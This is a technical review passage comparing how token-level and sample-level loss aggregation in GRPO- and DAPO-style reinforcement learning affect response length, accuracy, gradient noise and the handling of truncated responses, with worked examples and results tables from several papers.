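If weak penalties on long wrong responses had caused most of the growth, wrong responses should have grown faster than correct ones, but both grew at almost the same rate. The figures exclude truncated responses, so they may omit some of the longest wrong ones, but including those would not explain why correct responses grew eightfold. The paper attributes the gap between the two rows to difficulty, since harder questions need longer responses and produce more errors.

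### The gap between correct and wrong responses

*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* has the cleanest comparison of the two losses. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota turned off overlong reward shaping and made one update per batch, so every update used fresh responses. They kept DAPO's dynamic sampling and left out the KL penalty in both runs.

They tracked the difference in mean length between correct and wrong responses (correct minus wrong), divided by the mean length of all responses. For example, if correct responses average 3,000 tokens, wrong ones 7,000, and all responses 5,000, the value is −0.8. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the sample-level loss produced a large negative value, which they interpret as a failure to suppress long wrong responses.

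The sample-level loss caused no such trouble on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which had already learned from a stronger model's output to write long chains of thought. Its responses to a given prompt also varied less in length. Early in training, their standard deviation was 0.45 times the mean, compared with 1.10 times for the Qwen3 model. When the responses in a group have similar lengths, the two losses weight them similarly, so the choice of loss should matter most for base models whose response lengths are erratic.

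The same team tried GFPO (Group Filtered Policy Optimization), which in their version sampled 16 responses per prompt and trained on the eight shortest. They expected shorter outputs, but responses grew longer than in the DAPO baseline on both models, especially late in training. They hypothesize that the filter also removed the long wrong responses, so the model never learned to avoid them. This supports DAPO's case for penalizing such responses, although GFPO's standard definition also uses GRPO's averaging, which could have contributed.

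### Does the direction depend on which responses are long?

The token-level loss may lengthen responses when the long ones in a group are mostly right and shorten them when the long ones are mostly wrong, which would reconcile the results. *EviRover* (2026), a paper on agents that search and inspect images, describes the same link between the sign of the advantage and response length, and adds that a few very long attempts can dominate the update.

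Averaging over tokens gives a long wrong response a larger total penalty than a short one, so *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, overgeneralizes when it claims that this averaging rewards length regardless of correctness. The guide advises suspecting this loss when length rises and accuracy stays flat, a symptom close to the one that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* attributes to GRPO's averaging.

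A simplified calculation shows when each loss should push length up or down. Treat the responses in a group as equally likely options, and suppose an update changes each one's log-probability in proportion to its token weight times its advantage. With $\bar{T}$ for the group's mean length, the expected length changes in proportion to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{G} w_i\,\hat{A}_i\,(T_i-\bar{T})$$

The advantages sum to zero, so with two reward values this reduces to

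$$\Delta_{\text{token}} \propto \bar{T}_+ - \bar{T}_-, \qquad \Delta_{\text{sample}} \propto \overline{(1/T)}_- - \overline{(1/T)}_+$$

where the bars in the second expression denote averages of 1/T over the wrong and correct responses. The token-level loss therefore pushes length towards whichever side has the longer mean, as the proposed explanation predicts. The sample-level loss depends on reciprocals of length, so the shortest responses matter most. The two losses can push the same group in opposite directions:

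| Correct responses (tokens) | Wrong responses (tokens) | Sample-level loss | Token-level loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 and 3,000 | 500 and 9,500 | Longer | Shorter |
| 50 and 450 | 200 and 200 | Shorter | Longer |

In the first group, GRPO mainly discourages the 500-token failure, while the token-level loss also substantially discourages the 9,500-token one. This resembles the mathematics runs. In the second group, GRPO mainly reinforces the 50-token success, as it may have done in Countdown. Yu et al. and Lian could therefore both be right. However, the lengths in the table are invented, and neither paper reports the lengths of correct and wrong responses within groups, which a direct test would need.

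Work on training with only one kind of response is consistent with this. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and wrong responses than when it used only correct ones. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that averaging within each response shortens outputs when most are correct and lengthens them when most are wrong. It predicts little effect in GRPO, where the positive and negative contributions roughly balance, and a larger effect in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses instead of single tokens. The number of correct responses also changes the size of GRPO's push, but not its direction, in the calculation above.

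There is also good evidence that long responses in mathematics are more often wrong. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found this across six benchmarks, even among responses that finished well before the limit. But these results pool responses to different problems, while the loss compares multiple responses to the same problem. Hard problems can produce both long responses and many errors, even if the longer attempts at each problem are more likely to succeed.

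If wrong responses are longer on average, the calculation predicts that the token-level loss will make responses shorter over time. But responses became longer in the DAPO run, as they did under Dr. GRPO. Longer attempts may have been better on the problems that mattered most for learning, or habits such as checking may have spread from one problem to another, an effect the calculation doesn't include.

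Settings unrelated to the averaging can also reverse the trend in response length. When Nohara and colleagues first used DAPO's batch settings, with 512 prompts and sixteen updates per round, responses began to shrink and validation scores fell. With 64 prompts and one update, length rose throughout training. They suspect the cause was that the software generating responses and the software training the model computed increasingly different probabilities. A difference in length between two runs is therefore weak evidence about the loss unless the batch settings match.

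### Are longer responses more accurate?

Whether longer responses are better depends on the model. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model did best at an intermediate length, while the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base generally rose as its responses lengthened. Nohara and colleagues suggest that the Qwen3 model still had to learn reasoning patterns by generating long, exploratory outputs, whereas the distilled model already had them.

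For the distilled model, they sampled many responses to each problem and examined the distribution of final answers. When responses were longer than the best length, the most common answer was correct at least as often as before, but the answers varied more, so a single response was less likely to be right. When responses were too short, the most common answer was wrong more often. Truncation doesn't explain the decline in accuracy at long lengths, because the pattern persisted when they raised the evaluation limit from 32K to 64K tokens.

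Most of the variation in length came from explicit length penalties of different strengths, so these results don't show that switching the loss would move a model to its best length. But they do mean that we can't call Lian's longer responses or Dr. GRPO's shorter ones an improvement without measuring accuracy.

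## Does the token-level loss make training more stable or more accurate?

The DAPO team reported only a small accuracy gain from the token-level loss and recommended it mainly because it made training more stable. Later experiments give both claims mixed support. In controlled comparisons on models of up to 8 billion parameters, the two losses usually finished within about three points of each other, and which did better depended on the model. Two tests on models of about 30 billion parameters favour equal token weights more clearly, but they isolate the effect of DAPO's rule less well.

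Researchers also mean different things by stability. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, call a run stable if its training reward and benchmark scores improve steadily and internal measures such as entropy change without abrupt jumps. Other teams look only at how far accuracy falls after its peak, or only at how steadily it rises. A run can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

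### Base models and aligned models

In *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested common modifications to GRPO one at a time, using one codebase and one model family. For the loss comparison, they trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-8B: a base model that had only been pretrained, and an "aligned" model that Alibaba had already trained to reason and follow instructions. Each round sampled 8 responses to each of 128 problems, with a length cap of 8,192 tokens. The easy training set had 5,000 problems from a grade-school collection and the lowest level of the MATH benchmark. The hard set had 5,000 problems from DeepMath-103k, sampled to favor harder ones.

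On the base model, the token-level loss learned faster, reached a higher peak and held its accuracy better, especially with the hard data. Extra runs on medium and extremely hard problems gave similar results. On the aligned model, the sample-level loss learned faster and reached higher final accuracy in most settings. The team suggests that an aligned model already reasons well and consistently, so weighting its tokens equally is unnecessary or even harmful. This mostly restates the result, because the two losses differ only in how they weight responses of different lengths, and the comparison includes no measurements of those lengths.

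The results are accuracy curves without a table of scores, so we can't quantify either gap. The shaded bands show fluctuation within a single run, and the published configuration lists one random seed. The base model result is probably more reliable, because further training raised the aligned models' accuracy by only about 2% in the paper's baseline runs, which leaves little room for one loss to produce higher accuracy than the other.

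The batch settings also differ from DAPO's. The training batch of 1,024 responses is the same size as a full round of sampling, which implies one update per round, compared with DAPO's sixteen. Instability from reusing old responses would hardly show up in such a test.

Liu and colleagues then combined the token-level loss with an advantage that subtracts the group's mean reward but divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, and called the result Lite PPO. Lite PPO beat both GRPO and the full DAPO recipe on Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. This is weak evidence for the token-level loss, because DAPO uses it too. On the smaller model, GRPO and DAPO both collapsed soon after peaking, so the token-level loss was evidently not enough to keep DAPO stable.

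### Peak and final accuracy

*Balanced Aggregation*, the paper that named sign-length coupling, has the most useful table of scores. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a cap of 2,048 tokens and Qwen3-1.7B with a cap of 8,192. They used two sets of mathematics problems, DAPO's own and the larger Polaris set of about 53,000. Every run lasted 500 steps and used DAPO's clipping limits, with 16 responses to each of 128 prompts. Runs with the same model and problem set differed only in the rule for combining the token terms.

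They tested each model on five mathematics benchmarks and one coding benchmark, with eight responses per problem. The table gives average accuracy in percent, first at its peak and then at the last step:

| Training set | Model | Sample-level loss | Token-level loss | Balanced Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO-Math-17K | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.78 → 34.46 | 35.95 → 33.64 | 36.34 → 34.24 |
| DAPO-Math-17K | Qwen3-1.7B | 49.47 → 44.81 | 48.76 → 43.60 | 49.28 → 46.95 |
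| Polaris | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 34.05 → 31.72 | 35.39 → 32.92 | 34.23 → 33.19 |
| Polaris | Qwen3-1.7B | 48.12 → 46.14 | 48.42 → 43.49 | 48.79 → 46.40 |

The token-level loss had higher peak accuracy in three of the four settings, but the sample-level loss had higher final accuracy in three of the four. In every setting, accuracy fell further from its peak under the token-level loss, by an average of 3.7 points compared with 2.6 under the sample-level loss. This is some evidence against DAPO's claim that the token-level loss improves stability. But most of the difference comes from Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris, and in the other three settings the two drops differed by less than a point.

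Peak accuracy is somewhat misleading because it is the best of many evaluations on the test benchmarks, so a run whose scores fluctuate more is more likely to reach a high peak by chance. This could explain part of the token-level loss's small advantage at the peak. Last-step accuracy can understate a run's performance, since it comes from a single evaluation that may coincide with a temporary drop. Averaging over benchmarks helps, but the paper reports no repeated seeds, so we don't know how much two runs with the same loss would differ.

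Huang and colleagues conclude that the token-level loss performs better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the sample-level loss is more stable and accurate on Qwen3-1.7B. Six of the eight comparisons in the table fit that pattern. The exceptions are Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO's data, where the sample-level loss finished 0.8 points ahead, and Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris, where the token-level loss peaked 0.3 points higher. They also describe the token-level run on Qwen3-1.7B and Polaris as a severe collapse, but it lost 4.9 points, hardly more than the 4.7 points the sample-level run lost with the same model on DAPO's data.

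### Averaging correct and wrong responses separately

Balanced Aggregation, the method in the last column, keeps the token-level average but applies it to the correct and wrong responses separately. With k correct responses out of G, the objective is

$$J_{\mathrm{BA}} = \frac{k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{correct}} c_{i,t} \;+\; \frac{G-k}{G}\cdot\frac{1}{N_-}\sum_{\text{wrong}} c_{i,t}$$

where $N_+$ and $N_-$ are the numbers of tokens in the correct and wrong responses, and $c_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for one token, as before.

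When k of G responses are correct, the factors k/G and (G−k)/G cancel the difference in size between the advantages of correct and wrong responses. For example, if 4 of 16 responses are correct, the correct responses have a factor of 0.25 and an advantage of 1.73, and the wrong responses have a factor of 0.75 and an advantage of −0.58. Both products have a magnitude of 0.43, so the two sides balance regardless of response length.

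For the group in the earlier worked example, the weights of the four responses are:

| Response | Sample-level | Token-level | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.167 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.333 |
| Wrong, 4,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.143 |
| Wrong, 10,000 tokens | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.357 |

The correct responses get half the total weight, as they do under GRPO, instead of the 0.3 they get under DAPO. Among the correct responses, and among the wrong ones, longer responses still get more weight, so the 10,000-token failure gets more than it would under GRPO. This preserves part of DAPO's intended effect. The drawback is that a token in a correct response now has 2.3 times the weight of a token in a wrong one, whereas DAPO weights all tokens in the group equally.

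This version is for rewards with only two possible values. For other rewards, Huang and colleagues keep the two sides balanced by weighting each side by the total size of its advantages instead of its number of responses.

Balanced Aggregation had the smallest average drop, 2.0 points, and the highest final accuracy in three of the four settings, but the highest peak accuracy in only two. Huang and colleagues also measured how often at least one of the eight responses to a problem was correct, and there it finished last of the three methods with Qwen3-1.7B on Polaris. The method looks promising, but it doesn't outperform the others as consistently as Huang and colleagues claim.

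### Length spread and length gap

Huang and colleagues explain the reversal between the two models by the spread of response lengths (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and the gap in length between correct and wrong responses. A wide spread hurts the sample-level loss because tokens in long responses get much less weight than tokens in short ones. A large gap hurts the token-level loss because whichever group is longer dominates the update. Consistent with this explanation, Qwen2.5-Math-7B had a wider spread and generally a smaller gap than Qwen3-1.7B.

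The explanation is plausible, but two models are too few to test it, and these two also differ in size, model generation and length cap. They probably differ in training history as well, since Alibaba adds "Base" to the names of Qwen3 models that have only been pretrained, and the paper's name for its Qwen3 model lacks that word. If that model was the aligned version, the results also fit the simpler pattern in *Tricks or Traps*, where the token-level loss works better on a base model and the sample-level loss works better on an aligned one. The spread of lengths may connect the two findings, since Nohara and colleagues found it much wider in a small Qwen3 base model than in a distilled one.

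As further evidence of imbalance, Huang and colleagues plot the value of the loss while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Under the token-level loss it drifts well above zero, while under the other two rules it stays close to zero. A formula in *SPO++* (2026), a paper on training agents, accounts for the drift. If the advantages sum to zero over the responses, their average over tokens is

$$\frac{\sum_i T_i\hat{A}_i}{\sum_i T_i} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(T,\hat{A})}{\bar{T}}$$

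where $T_i$ is the length of response i and Cov is the covariance between length and advantage. In the worked example, the sum on top is 6,000 − 14,000 = −8,000, and dividing by 20,000 tokens gives −0.4. Before the first update every probability ratio is 1, so the token-level loss is +0.4, while the sample-level loss is exactly zero.

A loss above zero therefore confirms that wrong responses are longer than correct ones, but it doesn't show that the updates are harmful, because the optimiser uses the gradient of the loss, not its value. The drift also occurred on the model where the token-level loss did comparatively well. *SPO++* removes the offset by standardising the advantages over tokens, much as *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* does.

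### Is the token-level gradient noisier?

He, Luo and colleagues (2025) raise a different objection in *VL Norm*. They argue that long responses have noisier gradients, so giving them more weight makes the whole update noisier.

Let $g_i$ be the gradient from response $i$, summed over its $T_i$ tokens without dividing by length. If each token's contribution has about the same variance $V$, and these contributions are uncorrelated, the variance of $g_i$ is about $V T_i$. The gradient from a 10,000-token response then has about five times the variance of the gradient from a 2,000-token response.

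Now combine the responses using the token weights $w_i$ from the earlier comparison of GRPO and DAPO. If every $g_i$ has the true policy gradient ∇J as its mean, and the responses are independent, the combined gradient has

$$\text{mean} = \Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)\nabla J, \qquad \text{variance} = V\sum_i w_i^2\,T_i$$

The variances of different rules are not directly comparable, because a rule with larger weights produces a larger gradient as well as more noise. He and colleagues therefore divide the standard deviation by the size of the mean, which gives the coefficient of variation (CV), or the noise per unit of signal. Leaving out a factor that is the same for every rule, the results are

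$$\mathrm{CV}_{\mathrm{GRPO}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum_i 1/T_i}}, \qquad \mathrm{CV}_{\mathrm{DAPO}} \propto \frac{\sqrt{\sum_i T_i}}{G}$$

Dr. GRPO has the same coefficient of variation (CV) as DAPO. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, GRPO's CV is never higher than DAPO's, and the two are equal only when all responses have the same length.

In the worked example, the relative noise is 30.2 for GRPO and 35.4 for DAPO, so the token-level gradient is 17% noisier. The square of DAPO's noise divided by GRPO's equals the arithmetic mean of the response lengths divided by their harmonic mean, here 5,000 divided by 3,636, or 1.375. DAPO would therefore need about 38% more responses to match GRPO's relative noise. This disadvantage grows quickly as lengths vary more. If half the responses had 1,000 tokens and half had 20,000, which DAPO's cap allows, the token-level gradient would be about 2.3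 times as noisy as GRPO's.

He and colleagues checked how gradient variance grows with response length by sampling 128 responses to a mathematics question from Qwen2.5-7B. They measured how far each response's gradient lay from the average in selected layers. The squared distance rose roughly in proportion to length, and a few other examples gave similar results. This supports the variance formula, at least for one model before training. The responses in a group are not strictly independent because they share a mean reward, but He and colleagues point out that this matters less when that mean is close to the true expected reward.

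The assumption about the mean, that the expected gradient is the same for long and short responses, is harder to accept. Length is part of what the model generates, and long responses in mathematics are more often wrong, so their average gradient should differ from that of short ones. GRPO's lower noise then comes with the bias that *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* described, which the CV formula leaves out.

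This also affects the paper's own proposal, VL Norm, which gives each token in response i the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{T_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_j T_j^{-\alpha}}$$

where M is a constant, such as the length cap, and α is between 0 and 1. With α = 0 the rule is the same as Dr. GRPO's. With α = 1 it has the lowest variance, and the weights are in the same proportions as GRPO's. The difference from GRPO is that the token weights always sum to 1/M across the responses, whereas GRPO's sum shrinks as responses get longer. He and colleagues call the method unbiased for every α. That again assumes that length and expected gradient are unrelated.

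### Scores under each rule

He and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters on mathematics and on Countdown, the arithmetic game that Lian also used. They sampled 10 responses to each of 128 prompts, made four updates per round and used the same advantage formula for every rule in the table below. For Countdown, VL Norm used α = 1, and for mathematics it used 0.75. The figures are accuracy in percent at each run's best checkpoint:

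| Task, model and length cap | GRPO's rule | DAPO's rule | Dr. GRPO's rule | VL Norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 3B, 3,072 | 81.1 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 84.7 |
| Countdown, 3B, 8,192 | 87.4 | 84.1 | 81.9 | 89.8 |
| Countdown, 7B, 3,072 | 82.7 | 80.4 | 79.0 | 82.1 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 3,072 | 50.9 | 50.5 | 50.2 | 51.7 |
| Mathematics, 3B, 8,192 | 50.8 | 50.6 | 49.8 | 51.0 |
| Mathematics, 7B, 3,072 | 57.3 | 57.8 | 57.6 | 59.2 |

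Over the four settings with the shorter cap, GRPO's rule averaged 68.0 and DAPO's 67.2. Nearly all of the difference came from Countdown. In mathematics, the task DAPO was designed for, the two rules were within half a point of each other in every setting, and DAPO's was ahead on the 7-billion-parameter model. Countdown responses often ran past the length cap, and He and colleagues think these overlong responses dominated the gradient. Lian likewise found that DAPO's longer responses on Countdown did not necessarily make it more accurate.

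The 0.8-point gap between GRPO and DAPO is not strong evidence that noisier gradients hurt DAPO, because scores differ by more between rules that should be equally noisy. DAPO's and Dr. GRPO's rules have the same CV, yet their averages differ by 1.0 points. GRPO's rule and VL Norm with α = 1 also share a CV, and their averages differ by 1.1 points. Something other than gradient noise must cause these differences, perhaps the overall size of the updates or chance variation between runs.

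The evidence on stability is also mixed. In Countdown, runs with DAPO's and Dr. GRPO's rules typically had sudden spikes in entropy, often with sharp drops in accuracy, while VL Norm kept entropy between 0.1 and 0.2. This fits the theory, but entropy did not differ significantly in the mathematics runs.

He and colleagues also measured how steadily accuracy rose, using the correlation between test scores and their order in time. A correlation of 1 means that accuracy rose in a straight line. DAPO's rule was steadier than GRPO's in four of the six settings and averaged 0.85 compared with 0.78, contrary to the theory. However, a run that improves quickly and then levels off also gets a lower correlation. GRPO's rule roughly followed that pattern in Countdown, where most of its progress came in the first 300 steps. A lower correlation may therefore reflect an early plateau rather than erratic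 training.

### Agents and denoising models

*Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that when training agents, the token-level loss can make training unstable late in a run if a batch contains many long failures. DAPO's team thought GRPO penalised such responses too weakly, but here the penalty seems too strong. One possible reason is that lowering the probability of some tokens must raise the probability of others, and a wrong response doesn't show which ones should rise. If most of the weight goes to wrong responses, probability may spread to continuations that are no better.

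An agent's attempt at a task can also become several training samples, for instance when the software splits its text into tokens again between turns. GRPO's averaging then gives more weight to attempts that produce more samples. *Agent Lightning v1.0* therefore recommends averaging the loss over all the tokens of an attempt, and then over attempts. This is the sample-level loss with a whole attempt in place of a response. The paper considers the token-level loss equally sound in theory and rejects it only because of the instability seen in practice. According to He and colleagues, the developers of GLM-4.1V-Thinking, a vision-language model, also found averaging within each response more stable.

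*Reinforcement Learning from Denoising Feedback* (2026) compared the token-level and sample-level losses on denoising language models, which refine many tokens at once instead of writing them in order. The token-level loss led to faster learning and fewer spikes in the loss. The sample-level loss did slightly worse even though both runs limited the size of the gradient. Because these models generate text so differently, the result supports DAPO only indirectly.

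### Tests on larger models

The controlled comparisons above used models of at most 8 billion parameters and length caps of at most 8,192 tokens, whereas DAPO trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a cap of 20,480. A longer cap lets response lengths vary more, which makes GRPO's weights more uneven but also makes the token-level gradient noisier. It can also widen the length gap between correct and wrong responses. The small-scale results therefore may not hold under DAPO's conditions.

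ByteDance Seed's own follow-up, *VAPO* (2025), is closer to DAPO in scale. It trained the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and reached 60.4% on AIME 2024. Removing the token-level loss lowered the score by 7 points. Three repeats of the full method peaked between 60% and 61%, so the drop is unlikely to be chance, unless runs with the sample-level loss vary much more. Like DAPO, *VAPO* uses the token-level loss because the sample-level loss penalizes faulty long responses too weakly.

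However, this result may not carry over to DAPO. VAPO is a version of PPO with a value model, so the formulas for the balance between correct and wrong responses, which assume one advantage per response, don't directly apply to it. The 7-point difference also comes from removing the token-level loss from a recipe whose other parts the team had chosen to work with that loss.

Zheng and colleagues, from Alibaba's Qwen team, used a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parameters for each token. Their baseline sums the token terms without dividing by response length, which gives tokens equal weight and makes it closest to Dr. GRPO. When they added the division by length, training stayed stable but performance was lower.

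Their theory gives a reason to expect the loss in performance. The reward belongs to the whole response, so the exact correction for changes in the model since sampling is the ratio of the whole response's probabilities. This is the product of the ratios of its tokens. If each token's ratio is $1+\delta_t$ and every $\delta_t$ is small, then

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1+\delta_t) \approx 1+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_t$$

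The right-hand side has the same gradient as a plain sum of the token ratios. The sum of the token terms therefore approximates the true objective well while the model stays close to the version that generated the responses. Dividing each response's terms by its own length scales responses of different lengths by different factors, so the approximation fails. DAPO avoids this within a batch by dividing every response's terms by the same number.

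The approximation gets worse as responses get longer. If every token's ratio is 1.0001, the product over 1,000 tokens is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.1, but over 20,000 tokens the product is 7.4 and the approximation gives 3. Real deviations go in both directions and partly cancel, so the error is usually smaller than this. But making many updates from one batch of very long responses, as DAPO does, makes the approximation less accurate whichever loss is used. Zheng and colleagues found that once they made several updates per batch, keeping their mixture-of-experts model stable required both clipping and a technique that reuses the same selection of parameters for each token during training.

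## What happens when truncated responses are left out of the loss?

The token-level loss gives the most weight to the longest responses, including the truncated ones, which count as wrong by default. Suppose 12 of 16 responses to a problem are correct, three are wrong, and one was close to the right answer when the software stopped it at 20,480 tokens. The truncated response has an advantage of −1.73, so the update makes every step of its sound reasoning less probable. If the other fifteen average 5,000 tokens, the truncated response has 21% of the group's weight in the loss, compared with 6% under GRPO.

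*DAPO* argues that this penalty can confuse the model about whether its reasoning was valid. Truncated responses can also receive too much reward. *Tricks or Traps* found that weaker models sometimes reach the right answer and then keep writing aimlessly until they hit the cap. The checker finds the answer and gives the full reward, so training reinforces the rambling too.

With overlong filtering, the update neither reinforces truncated responses nor discourages them directly.

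### How the masking works

The software samples a group of responses and marks those that reached the cap without an end marker. It computes the advantages, sets the loss terms of the marked responses to zero, and divides the remaining sum by a token count. With $m_i = 0$ for a truncated response and $m_i = 1$ for a finished one, the objective for a group is

$$J = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{G} m_i \sum_{t=1}^{T_i} c_{i,t}$$

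where $c_{i,t}$ is the clipped term for one token, as before, and D is the token count. The DAPO paper says only that filtering masks the loss of truncated samples. An implementation still has to decide whether their rewards count in the group mean and whether their tokens count in D.

According to kalomaze, in *Don't Exclude Rollouts From Your RL Training Runs*, a practitioner's blog post, DAPO-style masking computes the advantages first, so each truncated response's −1 stays in the group mean. The alternative is to remove truncated responses before computing the mean. The choice matters a good deal when many responses are truncated. Take a group of 16 with 6 correct responses, 2 finished but wrong, and 8 truncated:

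| | Truncated rewards kept in the mean | Truncated rewards removed from the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage of each correct response | +1.29 | +0.58 |
| Advantage of each finished wrong response | −0.77 | −1.73 |
| Contribution of truncated responses | 0 | 0 |
| Sum of the remaining advantages | +6.20 | 0 |

If the mean reward still includes the eight truncated failures, they lower it and so raise the advantage of a correct response, even though the loss otherwise ignores them. The finished responses then gain probability on balance. If the mean also excludes the truncated responses, finished responses are compared only with each other.

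Removing truncated rewards from the mean can also leave a group with no training signal. If eight responses are correct and the other eight are truncated, every remaining reward is the same and every advantage is zero. DAPO's dynamic sampling wouldn't filter out this group, because it counts correct answers and would find eight out of 16. If the truncated rewards stayed in the mean, each correct response would still have an advantage of +1.

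*What Broke & Why*, the practitioners' guide, describes a run that failed in much this way. Many of its responses were good but long, and they routinely hit the cap. Masking them discarded most of the batch, and the few responses left in each group rarely differed in reward. The gradient shrank, the reward stopped rising, and the loss did not reveal the cause. The remedy was to raise the cap so these responses could finish. According to the guide, masking is harmless when truncation is rare.

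The token count D affects the size of the update. According to Hugging Face's trainer documentation, its DAPO loss divides by the number of active tokens in the batch, and the option to exclude truncated responses is off by default. If "active" leaves out masked tokens, the weight that truncated responses would have had goes to the finished ones. Suppose the eight finished responses above average 4,000 tokens and the cap is 8,192. Each token then has a weight of 1/32,000 if D counts only the finished responses, and about a third of that, 1/97,536, if D counts all sixteen.

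If the whole mini-batch shares one denominator, including the truncated responses' tokens in it only rescales the update. AdamW largely cancels a constant rescaling, but not one that varies from step to step, so counting every token would make updates smaller whenever truncation increased. DAPO's published formula uses a separate denominator for each prompt's group of responses, so counting every token would also shift weight away from the prompts with the most truncated responses.

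### DAPO's accuracy and entropy curves

The DAPO paper plots accuracy on AIME 2024 and entropy over training, with and without filtering truncated responses from the loss. Yu and colleagues report that filtering made training significantly more stable and improved performance. It adds six points in their results table, although according to verl's documentation, as kalomaze quotes it, the best run did not use it.

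The plot is weaker evidence for filtering than this suggests. DAPO presents it as a test of filtering in the text, but the caption labels the change as overlong reward shaping, which also includes the soft punishment. The curves could therefore show the effect of either technique or both. The discussion of the plot also doesn't explain how entropy changed or what change would indicate stability.

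To interpret the result, we also need to know how many responses hit the cap. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's model, reports that response length in DAPO's training settled at around 5,000 tokens. That is far below the cap, so most responses were probably finishing without truncation by that stage. But filtering was the first change the team added to plain GRPO, and truncation may have been more common in the early runs that tested it.

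### Accuracy among finished responses

*EasyPPO* (Zhou, Mang and colleagues, 2026) raises the most serious objection to filtering out truncated responses. The paper shows that filtering can train a model to give correct answers in the responses it completes, without training it to finish within the length limit.

Let C be the event that a response finishes before the cap, $\pi(\tau)$ the probability of response τ, and R its reward. The mean reward among finished responses is

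$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{\tau \in C}\pi(\tau)R(\tau)}{P(C)}$$

Both the numerator and the denominator depend on the model, so differentiating the fraction gives two terms:

$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}[R\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau) \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]\,\nabla\log P(C)$$

The gradient of $\log P(C)$ equals the average of $\nabla\log\pi(\tau)$ over finished responses, so the two terms combine:

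$$\nabla\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R \mid C])\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau) \mid C\big]$$

The right-hand side describes the update in a filtered run that also removes truncated responses from the baseline. The run subtracts the mean reward of the finished responses from each finished response's reward, then adjusts that response's probability in proportion to the difference. The run therefore maximizes the mean reward among finished responses, and its objective does not directly reward finishing.

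If accuracy is measured only on finished responses, a model that finishes 50% of the time and is right on 80% of those attempts scores higher than one that finishes 90% of the time and is right on 70% of them, although the first solves 40% of problems and the second solves 63%. A model can also improve its score by running past the length cap on attempts that are going badly.

The result changes if the truncated rewards stay in the baseline. The filtered update is then

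$$\mathbb{E}\big[(R - \mathbb{E}[R])\,\nabla\log\pi(\tau) \mid C\big] = \nabla\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + \big(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)\nabla\log P(C)$$

The added term favors finishing whenever finished responses earn more than the average response. If every truncated response gets −1 and p is the probability of finishing, the coefficient of $\nabla\log P(C)$ is $(1-p)(\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]+1)$. Without filtering, and on the same scale, it would be $\mathbb{E}[R \mid C]+1$. Filtering therefore reduces the push to finish to a fraction 1 − p of its original strength. For the two models in the example, the coefficients are:

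| | Finishes 50%, then right 80% | Finishes 90%, then right 70% |
|---|---|---|
| No filtering | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| Filtering, truncated rewards kept in the baseline | 0.8 | 0.14 |
| Filtering, truncated rewards removed from the baseline | 0 | 0 |

So the push is substantial when half the responses are truncated and nearly vanishes when a tenth are. The weaker push may be acceptable, because filtering also has less effect when truncation is rare. Zhou and colleagues show that the difference between the filtered and unfiltered updates is at most proportional to the truncation rate, provided there is a limit on how large any response's gradient can be.

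Their derivation is for PPO, where a value model supplies the baseline. GRPO uses the group mean as its baseline, so the two ways of computing that mean should differ in the same way. However, the derivation uses a simplified version of training that treats a whole response as one action, omits clipping, and assumes that the value model is accurate. Zhou and colleagues note that the result may not hold when the value model scores each token separately.

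Kalomaze argues that masking puts no pressure on the model to avoid what it masks. Kalomaze also criticizes DAPO-style masking for a second bias, because truncated responses still affect the baseline even though the loss ignores them. By the derivation above, this second bias is useful because it provides the only remaining pressure on the model to finish its responses once truncated ones are filtered out.

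### What happened to truncation in the EasyPPO runs

Zhou and colleagues tested the prediction using PPO with a value model, so their curves don't directly show what would happen under DAPO. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 200 coding problems whose solutions earn graded scores, with 32 responses to each of 16 prompts and a cap of 32,768 tokens. One run had no filtering, and another filtered truncated responses out of both the policy and value-model updates. The third, which they call actor-only filtering, filtered them out of only the policy updates.

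When truncated responses were filtered out for both models, the mean reward among finished responses rose, but the truncation rate approached 100% and the overall reward stayed low, as the derivation predicts. Without filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Actor-only filtering was the most stable and had the highest overall reward, but truncation spiked and the reward dropped near step 160.

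The team repeated the comparison on mathematics with DAPO's training problems, a base model and a cap of 8,192 tokens. Filtering truncated responses out of both models' losses again increased truncation, and both training and AIME scores declined. The run that filtered only the actor's loss performed about as well as the unfiltered run at first but later collapsed. Its best AIME 2024 score was 60.7%, compared with 64.1% without filtering.

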